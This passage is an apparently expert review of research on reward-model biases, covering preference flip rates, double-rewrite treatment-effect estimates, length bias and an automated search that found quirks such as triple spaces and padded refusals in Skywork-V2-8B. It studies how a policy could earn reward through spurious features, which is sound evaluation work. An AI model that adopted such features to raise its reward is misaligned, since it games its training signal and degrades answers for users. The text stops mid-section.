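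A model whose margins are small relative to how much its scores usually move will have high flip rates for every attribute. On HelpSteer2, when the rewriter improved rejected responses, pythia had much higher flip rates than v1 and v2 for every attribute. Jiang and colleagues describe pythia as more sensitive on this test, but small margins would produce the same pattern, and the flip rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

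Rankings within one model are safer, because every attribute faces the same margins. They aren't immune, though. Suppose that making a response less clear always lowers its score by 1.0, while making it more harmful lowers its score by 3.0 in 30% of cases and has no effect in the rest:

| Edit | Average fall | Flip rate if every margin is 0.5 | Flip rate if every margin is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
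| Less clear | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| More harmful | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |

The ranking reverses between the two columns even though the reward model is the same. Different margins could therefore, in principle, produce a low tau between two models with the same preferences. Margins probably don't fully explain the result for v2, because the attributes that moved up its list are the ones its extra training data was about, and wider margins would be unlikely to promote exactly those. Publishing the margins next to the flip rates would have settled the question.

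The flip rates may understate how much the models differ, because they were measured only on comparisons where all the models made the same choice. This filter removes the cases in which the models' preferences differed most visibly, and probably many close calls in which one model leaned the other way.

A reward model's ranking from edits to chosen responses also barely correlates with its ranking from edits to rejected ones. This can happen because a rejected response that is already harmless can't be made more harmless, so harmlessness can have a low flip rate among edits to rejected responses even if the reward model penalizes harm severely. Still, no single ranking describes v2's preferences. Its unusual ranking came from edits that made chosen responses worse. For edits that improve rejected responses in the same dataset, v2 and pythia have the most similar rankings of any two models,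 with a tau of 0.73.

### Random edits reverse choices too

The random edits that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline give a reason to trust the results for chosen responses less. The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one of fifteen edits reversed the choice:

| Dataset | Chosen response, random edits | Chosen response, attribute edits | Rejected response, random edits | Rejected response, attribute edits |
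|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 64% | 76% | 38% | 85% |
| helpful | 84% | 81% | 23% | 98% |
| HelpSteer2 | 86% | 83% | 5% | 39% |

Random edits to chosen responses were about as effective at making them lose as edits aimed at an attribute. The random edits changed the meaning of the text more, so they are not a perfect control. Even so, the results suggest that nearly any sufficiently large change to a chosen response can make it lose. If making responses less assertive reverses 20% of choices, some of those reversals may happen simply because the text was changed. Measuring how often meaningless edits of the same size reverse choices would show how many.

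An edit to a rejected response can reverse the preference only by adding something the reward model scores highly, which random edits seldom do. Compared with a reversal from editing the chosen response, such a reversal is stronger evidence that the rewriter made a relevant change, although it may not be the change the attribute's name suggests.

General fragility probably doesn't explain v2's ranking on the harmless dataset. It would raise all fifteen flip rates, and it wouldn't explain why harm-related attributes rank highest for v2 but not for v1 when both models scored the same edited texts.

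### The dog-fighting example

Flip rates don't show what the edited responses looked like, so Jiang and colleagues also searched for representative examples. For each comparison, they ranked the attributes by how far each edit moved the score towards reversing the choice. They then computed Kendall's tau between this local ranking and the model's overall ranking by flip rate, separately for the chosen and the rejected response. They treated the comparison with the highest sum of the two values as the most representative.

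For v2 on the harmless dataset, this procedure picked a prompt about betting on dog fights, and v2's preferences there were what a developer would hope for. The chosen response avoids answering directly. v2's preference reversed when that response was edited to answer, to be more harmful, or to be less relevant. The first two edits added more discussion of dog fights. v2 also scored the rejected response higher when it was edited to argue against the betting.

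Some score increases were undesirable. The chosen response scored higher when the rewriter made it less appropriate and less neutral by adding language disrespectful to the user. An edit that introduced false information also raised the score. Edits that added details on how to spot winning dogs raised the rejected response's score, in one case above the chosen response's.

The rewriter added the details about winning dogs in its edits for answering the question and for sensitivity. These edits were supposed to improve the rejected response, but it is hard to see how betting tips make a response more sensitive. If one of these edits reverses a choice, the reversal counts towards that attribute's flip rate, even though the edit may not have improved the attribute. Anyone who saw only the flip rates would then conclude that v2 rewards sensitivity.

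The rude edit is also ambiguous. Disrespect towards someone who bets on dog fights can read as stronger disapproval, and v2's training data may have led it to reward disapproval of such things. Or the rewriter may have changed the refusal's length or directness along with its politeness. Each attribute gets only one edit, so there is no equally disapproving but more polite version to compare it with.

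"Representative" here is judged by Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the attributes and ignores whether a score went up or down. An example can match the overall ranking closely because harmlessness is near the top, even if an attribute near the bottom raises the score in this example and slightly lowers it in most others. The selection procedure therefore doesn't show that v2's higher score for rudeness is typical. The example does show that v2 gave a higher score to this particular rude text, which nobody would have learned from the two original responses.

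### The phone-number example

Jiang and colleagues also compared v1 and v2 on the example from the harmless dataset whose local rankings, for edits to the chosen response, best matched both models' overall rankings. The prompt is about a phone number. The chosen response doesn't give out private information, while the rejected response tries to find out details about the number's owner. Both models preferred the chosen response.

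| | Five edits that lowered the score most | Which of these reversed the choice |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness, informativeness | all five |
| v2 | sensitivity, informativeness, helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance | sensitivity, informativeness |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 did not detect the privacy problem and scored the response on its manner and helpfulness, whereas v2 reacted to harmful and sensitive content. They write that v2's preference "has a more trustworthy basis than v1's".

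They describe an important possibility, that two reward models that agree on a comparison may disagree once a policy starts producing responses that the comparison data didn't cover. Accuracy figures would not reveal this risk. But this example is weak evidence for it, because both edits that reversed v2's choice also reversed v1's. Sensitivity, the attribute closest to privacy, is on both lists, as are informativeness and relevance. If v1's margin were narrower relative to the size of its scores, it would show more reversals than v2 even if both models made their choice for the same reasons.

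The remaining evidence is that the harmlessness edit is among the five most damaging for v2 but not for v1. This fits the overall rankings and what OpenAssistant reports about the training data. As evidence of the reasons for this one choice, however, it rests on a single edited text per attribute. A more direct test would be to write several versions of the chosen response that disclose more or less about the owner in the same tone, and see whether v1's score changes.

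### Does rudeness raise the reward?

Jiang and colleagues tested the disrespectful wording from the dog-fighting example on a larger sample. They inserted the words "the hell" into responses in 110 comparisons and counted how often the ruder version scored higher than the original. They also added two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, OffsetBias-RM and version 0.2 of Skywork's reward model. The ranges in the last column are the usual 95% intervals for samples of this size.

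| Reward model | Ruder version scored higher | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| pythia | 75% | 66–82% |
| v1 | 51% | 42–60% |
| v2 | 56% | 47–65% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 30% | 22–39% |
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 15% | 10–23% |

Only pythia clearly favours the ruder version. The results for v1 and v2 are consistent with chance, so the dog-fighting example doesn't reflect a general preference for disrespect in v2. Having no preference is still a fault, because the reward model then gives a policy no incentive to leave out "the hell".

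The two 8-billion-parameter models tend to score disrespectful edits lower, and Skywork's does so strongly. Jiang and colleagues say that the preference for disrespectful edits also exists in these larger models, but this is true only in individual cases. Skywork's model scored about 16 of 110 responses (15%) higher when they were made rude.

This experiment avoids several problems with flip rates. It compares each response with its own altered copy, so the margin over a rejected response no longer matters, and it adds only two known words, whereas a rewriter might change twenty. But it doesn't show how much the score moved. Pythia's score may have risen only trivially in most of the 75% of cases where it rose. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of rudeness from that of informality, emphasis, or simply having two extra words. Inserting "on earth" in the same places would have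 been an easy control.

The three models that do worst here are also old. OpenAssistant published v1 in January 2023, v2 in February and pythia in April, and v2 averages 32.0 on RewardBench 2, not far above guessing. A developer can learn little from their particular faults about a reward model trained in 2026. When He and colleagues tried the method on a newer reward model, FsfairX, the method's explanations scored 0.75 for overall quality, against 1.29 for explanations that GPT-4o wrote.

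## How can the effect of one attribute be separated from everything else an edit changes?

Inserting "the hell" into a response adds two known words, but few attributes allow such a clean edit. To make an answer longer or more helpful, a rewriter has to write new sentences, and it may also correct the spelling or smooth the tone. If the score then rises, the better spelling may be the cause. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) proposes a correction. A language model rewrites each response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back, and the scores of these two rewrites are compared with each other instead of with the original's score. By this measure, length had a much smaller effect on several reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggests.

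### The average treatment effect

Let $W$ be 1 for a response that has some attribute and 0 for a response that lacks it. (For length, a researcher has to pick a cut-off between long and short.) Now imagine two versions of every response, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, identical in all other respects. The average treatment effect of the attribute on the reward is

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1))-r(X,Y(0))\big]$$

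where $X$ is the prompt and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset's population. The term comes from the statistics of experiments, in which the treatment might be a drug. As with patients, only one of the two versions exists, and the researcher has to estimate how the other would have scored.

The average can also cover only some of the responses. The effect on the treated (ATT) is the average over responses that already have the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average over those that lack it. The two can differ because removing the only useful paragraph from a good answer could lower the reward a lot, while adding a useful paragraph to a confused answer might raise it only a little.

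Unlike the preference flip rate, a treatment effect keeps the sign and size of every change in score and doesn't depend on the margin over a rival response.

### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of responses without it. Reber and colleagues call this estimator naive because attributes tend to occur together. Suppose that a reward model rewards length but not helpfulness, and that the helpful responses in a dataset tend to be long. The helpful responses will score higher, and the naive estimator will show an effect of helpfulness that doesn't exist, no matter how large the dataset is.

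The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with an edited copy, as Jiang and colleagues do. This keeps the topic and most of the content fixed, but any other change that the rewriter makes counts as part of the effect. The double-rewrite estimator compares the edited copy with a second copy, which the rewriter makes by reversing the first edit. Write $\text{Re}_1(y)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\text{Re}_0(y)$ for one that lacks it. Leaving out the prompt, the two estimators compute:

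| Estimator | If the original has the attribute | If the original lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $r(y)-r(\text{Re}_0(y))$ | $r(\text{Re}_1(y))-r(y)$ |
| Double rewrite | $r(\text{Re}_1(\text{Re}_0(y)))-r(\text{Re}_0(y))$ | $r(\text{Re}_1(y))-r(\text{Re}_0(\text{Re}_1(y)))$ |

The average of the middle column estimates the ATT, and the average of the last column estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of those two, weighted by how many responses each covers.

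One of the paper's examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which ought not to matter to any reward model. FsfairX gave the review −7.6. Reber and colleagues told the rewriter, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to make the review start with a consonant and change nothing else. It wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars", correcting the typos although nobody had asked it to, and the score rose to −5.6. When it rewrote this version to start with a vowel again ("It was great to see some of..."), the score stayed at −5.6. The two estimates for this review are

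$$\text{single: } -7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0 \qquad\qquad \text{double: } -5.6-(-5.6)=0$$

The single-rewrite estimate is that starting with a vowel lowers the review's score by two points, but the typos caused that drop. The double-rewrite estimate avoids this mistake because it compares two texts written by GPT-4o, neither of which has typos.

### Two assumptions and a theorem

To work out when this cancellation is reliable, Reber and colleagues divide a response's properties into three groups: the target attribute $W$, the properties $Z$ that a rewriter leaves alone (such as topic or language), and the properties $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling and formatting).

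They assume that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be just as likely to fix typos or add formatting when it shortens a text as when it lengthens one. They also assume that these changes have an additive effect on the reward:

$$r(x,y)=a(x,w,z)+b(x,\xi)$$

Good spelling must therefore be worth the same amount in a long text as in a short one. Take a response that has the attribute. The first rewrite removes the attribute and leaves the accidental properties in some state $\xi_1$, and the second restores the attribute and leaves them in a state $\xi_2$. The difference between the two scores is

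$$\big[a(x,1,z)-a(x,0,z)\big]+\big[b(x,\xi_2)-b(x,\xi_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. The assumption about direction means that $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, so the second bracket is zero on average. The paper's theorem is that the double-rewrite estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are then unbiased, and that their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the error. The theorem also requires that the rewards are bounded and that the responses are an independent random sample.

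The assumptions are sufficient for the result but not necessary. In another of the film reviews, GPT-4o corrected the first sentence and left dozens of misspelled words in the rest. The spelling after the rewrite therefore still depended on the original, which the formal assumption rules out. The leftover typos didn't distort the comparison between the two rewrites, because both contained them. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.0520 and the two rewrites 0.0618 and 0.0620, so the single-rewrite estimate was about −0.010 and the double-rewrite estimate was close to zero.

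### When the double rewrite gives the wrong answer

Suppose that padding doesn't affect a reward model's score, but the model adds 1 to the score of any answer that contains a useful example. The rewriter adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes the example whenever it shortens one.

| Original | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Double-rewrite estimate for length |
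|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without an example | 2.0 | long, 3.0 | short, 2.0 | 3.0 − 2.0 = +1 |
| Long, with an example | 3.0 | short, 2.0 | long, 3.0 | 3.0 − 2.0 = +1 |

The estimated effect of length is +1 in every case, although length itself has no effect. The example's effect doesn't cancel because only one of the two rewritten texts contains the example. A larger sample wouldn't help, since the error is the same every time.

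Real rewrites show this kind of asymmetry. In one case, the original answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, contains a leftover placeholder for a web link. GPT-4o kept the placeholder when it lengthened the answer and dropped it when it shortened the answer again. ArmoRM gave 0.127 to the long version and 0.138 to the new short one, so the double-rewrite estimate is −0.011, but some of that may be a penalty for the placeholder. In another case, GPT-4o lengthened a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives by adding an explanation to the first item. The instruction was to change only the length, but a longer answer has to contain something more, and the instruction left open whether that should be filler or information.

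The method can also miss a real effect, because a rewriter can't always undo its own changes. One prompt asks for hit songs of the early 2000s. The original response lists five, with details of each, and scored 0.102. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s", which scored 0.059. When asked to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier introduction but didn't restore the list, and the result scored 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate for helpfulness is 0.043, but the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.009 because it treats the second rewrite as a helpful response when it isn't.

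Additivity can fail too. Suppose that surplus words lower the score of a polished text by 1 but don't affect the score of a text full of typos. GPT-4o polishes nearly everything, so the double-rewrite estimate would be about −1 even for a dataset of texts full of typos, where the true effect is 0. The estimate would instead measure the effect on text in GPT-4o's style. That may be more useful for predicting policy training, since a policy's responses are also machine-written.

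### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built test cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, they added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel, left the other reviews alone, and increased the share of misspelled words step by step. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on FsfairX's score, however many typos there are. The naive and single-rewrite estimates of this effect fell further below zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

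The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The classifier scores how positive a text is, and a review's length should hardly affect that score. The researchers assembled eleven datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first dataset, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long, while in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of the effect of length rose steeply from one dataset to the next. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but became increasingly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

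A third test used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores was unknown, but it should have stayed constant as the researchers made helpful responses in the dataset increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose, while both rewrite estimates stayed roughly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate changing less.

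The tests are good evidence that double rewriting removes errors caused by correlations in the dataset. Reber and colleagues suggest that they can also reveal whether rewriting errors cancel, because an estimate with leftover errors would shift along with the correlations. That is true of some errors, but a useful example that appears only in lengthened texts would add the same +1 in all eleven datasets, so the estimate would look stable. Testing length on a sentiment classifier doesn't rule this out, since such a classifier wouldn't be expected to score useful examples higher. The only test that combines a reward model with a known effect concerns the first letter of a review, which a rewriter can change without adding any content.

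### How far rewriters can be trusted

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how large off-target changes are in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked language models, including GPT-4o, to rewrite texts, and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length before and after. If each property is an axis, a request such as "more formal and slightly shorter" is a direction, and the rewrite's movement can be split into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. For the best model, the part at right angles was typically 0.718 of the total distance moved. By Pythagoras, the part along the requested direction was about 0.70, so the text moved about as far away from that direction as along it. Telling the models not to change anything else was ineffective, and Reber and colleagues rely on nearly the same instruction.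 However, Reber and colleagues made easier requests, naming only one attribute, whereas Chang and colleagues asked for changes of a particular size in three properties at once.

Smaller requests can also have side effects. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked language models to correct only the grammar of essays people wrote in 2021, but the models still changed the meaning significantly.

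Large side effects don't invalidate the double rewrite if they are the same in both directions. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes side effects that may well be of this kind. After a language model rewrote a text, classifiers that guess an author's personality were more likely to attribute it to someone agreeable, open to experience and introverted. If a rewriter makes every text sound a little more agreeable, whatever the instruction, the added agreeableness cancels out.

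Other evidence suggests that the direction of an edit does matter. When given a plain instruction, the rewriter that He and colleagues tested was clearly worse at removing a behaviour than at adding one. If removals damage more of the surrounding text, the off-target changes depend on direction, and some of their effect will end up in the estimate. Combining the double rewrite with quoted passages should reduce the problem.

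Some attributes don't apply to some responses. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to find such cases, and used only datasets where the attribute made sense for every response. They concede that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective.

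Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that no edit changes an attribute alone, because the change always comes in some particular wording. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone isn't enough to show gender bias. They propose comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters about as many words. When they applied this control to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. They still found a clear gender bias with this control in a task about guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

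This criticism applies with most force to flip rates. An average treatment effect is less exposed because random rises and falls in the score cancel. But it is still the effect of the particular wording that one rewriter produces for one instruction, and a different rewriter might produce a different effect. (One remedy, which a later method adopts, is to use several rewriters.)

A more precise instruction would help with length in particular. *RATE* prompted the rewriter for a longer or shorter answer. In *VoirDire* (2026), the instruction for shortening reviews is to "Remove redundancy and filler only" and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. Pairing this with an instruction to add only filler would come much closer to measuring the effect of padding.

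Whether an attribute's effect should include the other changes it causes depends on the question. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built datasets by specifying how concepts influence one another and having a language model write texts from the resulting values. To produce a counterfactual, they reset one concept, let the change spread to everything that depends on it, and had the text generated again. Ordinary rewrites by language models agreed well with minimal edits by people but poorly with these counterfactuals. Similarly, if longer answers usually contain more examples, someone could argue that the examples are part of the effect of length. The ATE excludes them because it holds everything except the attribute fixed. That definition is better for finding spurious features, since the worry about length is that a policy could earn reward just by adding words.

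### Is length bias mostly an artefact?

Reber and colleagues compared naive and double-rewrite estimates for the real reward models on film reviews, answers from the ELI5 question-and-answer dataset, and HelpSteer. They divided each effect by the spread of the scores to make models with different scales comparable. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. They conclude from the length results that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

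The developers of OffsetBias-RM designed it to correct several supposed biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. The naive estimates show a clear improvement. The double-rewrite estimates show a smaller improvement in length bias, presumably because FsfairX had less of this bias to begin with than the naive estimates indicated. They also suggest that the correction may have introduced an unintended penalty for complexity.

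The eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers that *RATE* prints, with ArmoRM's scores, show how the length effect shrinks. Averaging them gives:

| Original answers | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four short ones | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Four long ones | +0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | +0.019 | +0.002 |

Tidier writing can't fully explain the difference. If GPT-4o's polish raises all scores by about the same amount, the single-rewrite estimate will be too high for short originals, where the polished version is the long one, and too low for long originals, where it is the short one. But the single-rewrite estimate is higher in both rows. The short originals may have been much messier, which would explain only the first row.

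A more likely explanation is that the first rewrite changes how much information the answer contains and the second doesn't change it back. GPT-4o adds explanations when it lengthens a short answer, then keeps a condensed version of them when it shortens the answer again, as happened with the solid-state drives. When it shortens a long answer first, it drops details that it can't recover later. The second rewrite then changes the number of words more than the information, so the double-rewrite estimate is closer to the effect of words alone. This would support Reber and colleagues' conclusion, though for a different reason from the one their theorem gives. But eight answers are far too few to confirm this, and the second rewrite might also change the length less than the first did.

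*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct check, because it used the same double rewrite on other reward models. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, lengthened each answer, and then shortened the longer version again. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the lengthened version higher 60.1% of the time. A majority of three human judges preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

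With 100 questions, 60.1% is only modestly above the 50% expected from a reward model whose scores don't depend on length. The gap of 26 percentage points between the reward models and the human judges is much harder to attribute to chance. So these models tend to reward lengthened answers that people find worse, and this time the naive comparison can't explain the result.

The lengthened answers contained more than padding. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the short answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, and uses noticeably more technical language. Some of the preference for length could therefore be a preference for detail or jargon. The human judges saw the same texts and mostly preferred the shorter ones, so people did not value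 whatever the reward models responded to.

Other papers still treat length bias as an established fact. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) states that reward models often give high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are, and measures the bias by counting characters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer responses are over-represented among the human-preferred ones in training data. Reward models could learn from this data that length is a sign of quality, but the over-representation doesn't show how much they have, because many of the longer responses were presumably better.

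Naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, and for the models in *RATE* the exaggeration may account for most of the apparent effect. But the claim that length bias is mainly an artefact is too broad, because the bias varies in size and direction between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found significant length effects in all five models they tested, and some of those models penalised verbose answers that were correct.

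## Can a search find spurious features that nobody listed?

A treatment effect measures an attribute that a researcher has already named. Few researchers would think to test whether a reward model gives higher scores to text with three spaces between the words. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose attributes, tested them on edited responses and had the language model vary the most promising ones. This search found the bias toward triple spaces and nine other biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model with 8 billion parameters.

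### Two numbers for every attribute

Let $A$ be a candidate attribute, $y$ a response to prompt $x$, and $y_A$ a copy of $y$ that a rewriter has edited to have the attribute. The search computes two averages over many prompts and responses:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_A)-r(x,y)\big],\qquad J(A)=P\big(\text{the judge model prefers } y_A \text{ to } y\big)$$

$R(A)$ is the average change in reward from adding attribute $A$, and $J(A)$ is the edited copy's win rate with a judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$, that is, when adding it raises the average reward even though the judge usually prefers the response without it.

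The full definition compares a copy of a response that has the attribute with a copy that lacks it. Most of the sampled responses already lacked the attributes, so Wang and colleagues saved money by using the original as the second copy. $R(A)$ is therefore a single-rewrite estimate, and it includes the effect of anything else the rewriter changed.

The rule for $J(A)$ leaves out some spurious features. Ending answers to Python questions with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge model's win rate was exactly 0.50. The rule doesn't count the phrase as a bias because the judge model showed no preference either way. The phrase is still spurious by the judge model's standard, and a policy could learn to end every answer with it.

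Wang and colleagues also considered a naive per-prompt estimate but rejected it because samples seldom contain rare attributes. For example, none of the sampled responses had triple spaces.

### The loop

The search ran separately on twenty handwritten topics, such as requests for a workplace email or for medical advice. A language model wrote the prompts for each topic, six other language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered them, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. The rest of the procedure is a loop:

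1. **Propose.** A language model reads several scored responses to the same prompt and suggests attributes that might explain the scores.
2. **Cluster.** The program merges suggestions that mean nearly the same thing. In the first round this leaves 64 attributes.
3. **Test.** A rewriter adds each attribute to responses from a small batch of prompts (16 in the first round, 32 later). The program computes $R(A)$, discards some of the attributes that do worst, and then does the same with $J(A)$.
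4. **Select.** The program keeps the 16 attributes with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$.
5. **Vary.** A language model sees how each surviving attribute has done so far and writes four variations of it. Old and new attributes then go back to step 2 together.

The fifth round of testing ends with at most ten attributes for each topic.

In step 1, the program reverses the scores, so that the response with the highest reward has the lowest number, and prompts a language model to describe what the low-scoring responses have in common. This makes the language model look for faults in responses that the reward model scored highly, whereas with the original scores it would probably list their virtues.

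Selection has to balance two goals, because the attribute that raises the reward most may not be the one the judge model rates lowest. Suppose three attributes have $(R,J)$ values of $(2.0, 0.40)$, $(1.0, 0.10)$ and $(0.8, 0.30)$. The second beats the third on both goals, but neither of the first two beats the other on both. The first two form the Pareto frontier, the set of attributes that no other attribute beats on both goals. The program selects the attributes on the frontier, finds the frontier of those that remain, and repeats until it has enough.

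An attribute that does well on a few dozen prompts may just have been lucky, and a search that tests hundreds of attributes will find some lucky ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the final candidates on unseen prompts with three rewriters: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They required the effect to appear with at least two of the three. To test this, they put the three p-values in order, $p_1<p_2<p_3$, and computed

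$$p = 17\times 2\,p_2$$

The factor of 2 is needed because, if at most one rewriter shows a real effect, the other two results are due to chance, and the middle p-value, $p_2$, can be no lower than the smaller of their two p-values. The factor of 17 corrects for testing 17 candidates. An attribute passes if $p$ is below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge model, so $p_2$ has to be below about 0.0003 for each model.

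### What it found in Skywork-V2-8B

The 17 candidates came from seven of the twenty topics, and the ten that passed the final test came from five topics. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriters.

| Topic of the prompts | Attribute added | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| The model's consciousness | short clarifications in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
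| The model's consciousness | claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Opinions on politics | opening claim to be objective "as an AI" | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Opinions on politics | triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories | advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
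| Conspiracy theories | encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Unethical behaviour | checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The seven failures show why the extra rewriters were necessary. One failed candidate was the use of long, multi-sentence bullet points in answers about TikTok ideas. It raised the reward by 6.37 with one rewriter, more than any other attribute, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. A researcher using only the first rewriter would have reported it as the largest bias.

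Two of the ten confirmed biases are weaker than they look, because the test treats the reward and the judge model separately. When the rewriters encouraged conspiracy theorists to gather evidence, the results were:

| Rewriter | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Second | 2.08 | 0.55 |
| Third | −0.17 | 0.11 |

The first and second rewriters meet the reward condition, and the first and third meet the judge condition. The attribute passes because each condition needs only two rewriters, but only the first rewriter's texts were both scored higher by the reward model and rated worse by the judge model. The same is true of the attribute about common mistakes that get people caught, except that the third rewriter also raised its reward by a tiny, statistically insignificant amount. Requiring the same two rewriters to meet both conditions would leave eight biases.

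Several of the ten attributes could also have a common cause. Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen edits for each of five randomly chosen attributes. For three of these attributes (the quotation, the mental health advice and the common mistakes), eight of the nine original responses are refusals, often only a line long. One edit added a sentence about seeing a professional to the reply "I can't help with that", which a conspiracy theorist had received, and lengthened it from 5 words to 18. The instructions told the rewriters to keep the approximate length, but that is impossible when adding a sentence to a five-word answer. Skywork-V2-8B may give higher scores to refusals with any added content. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

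Even then, the edits about common mistakes would be worrying. In one example, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert. The edited response still refuses, but it lists nervous behaviour and mismatched identification among the things that give people away. A reward model that scores this response above the original is rewarding it for including some of the help it refused to give.

### How the search arrived at triple spaces

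The triple spaces descend from a typo. One of the sampled responses contained one, and the language model that proposes attributes picked up on it. Three rounds of variation followed:

| Step | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

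Typos and doubled words lowered the reward, as they should. A stricter search would have discarded both and never reached the spacing. Both attributes could survive because in each round the program discards at most 40% of the attributes for low rewards, and because their win rates with the judge model were so low. An attribute with a win rate of 0.00 is on the Pareto frontier unless another attribute with the same win rate has a higher reward.

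The values in this table come from small batches. On unseen prompts, triple spaces raised the average reward by 1.00 to 1.27, and the judge model preferred the spaced-out version only 2% of the time. This is probably the cleanest result of the ten, because the edit requires no interpretation by the rewriter. The cumulative distributions of reward changes differed by at most 4 percentage points between any two rewriters. The largest gaps were 14 to 16 points for the claim to learn continuously, which a rewriter can word in many ways.

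The preference depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all twenty topics, with a sample of 240 for each:

| Topic of the prompts | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guide for an everyday task | +0.25 |
| Interpretation of a dream | −0.67 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
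| Short scientific explanation | −2.34 |
| Workplace email | −3.68 |

The change was positive for 13 of the 20 topics, though in two of those it was too small to distinguish from zero. Skywork-V2-8B responds strongly to triple spaces, but in opposite directions depending on the topic. These responses nearly cancel out, averaging about +0.07 over all 20 topics, so a test on an even mix of these prompts would have shown almost no effect.

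Wang and colleagues observe that the bias tends to appear when a conversational prompt asks for plain text. This fits the negative results for code and webpages, but the extra spaces were penalised most in emails and scientific explanations, which are also plain text. Nobody has explained why the spaces ever help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not learn the biases they found, and it might never discover this one because language models rarely write with extra spaces.

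### A description can be too narrow

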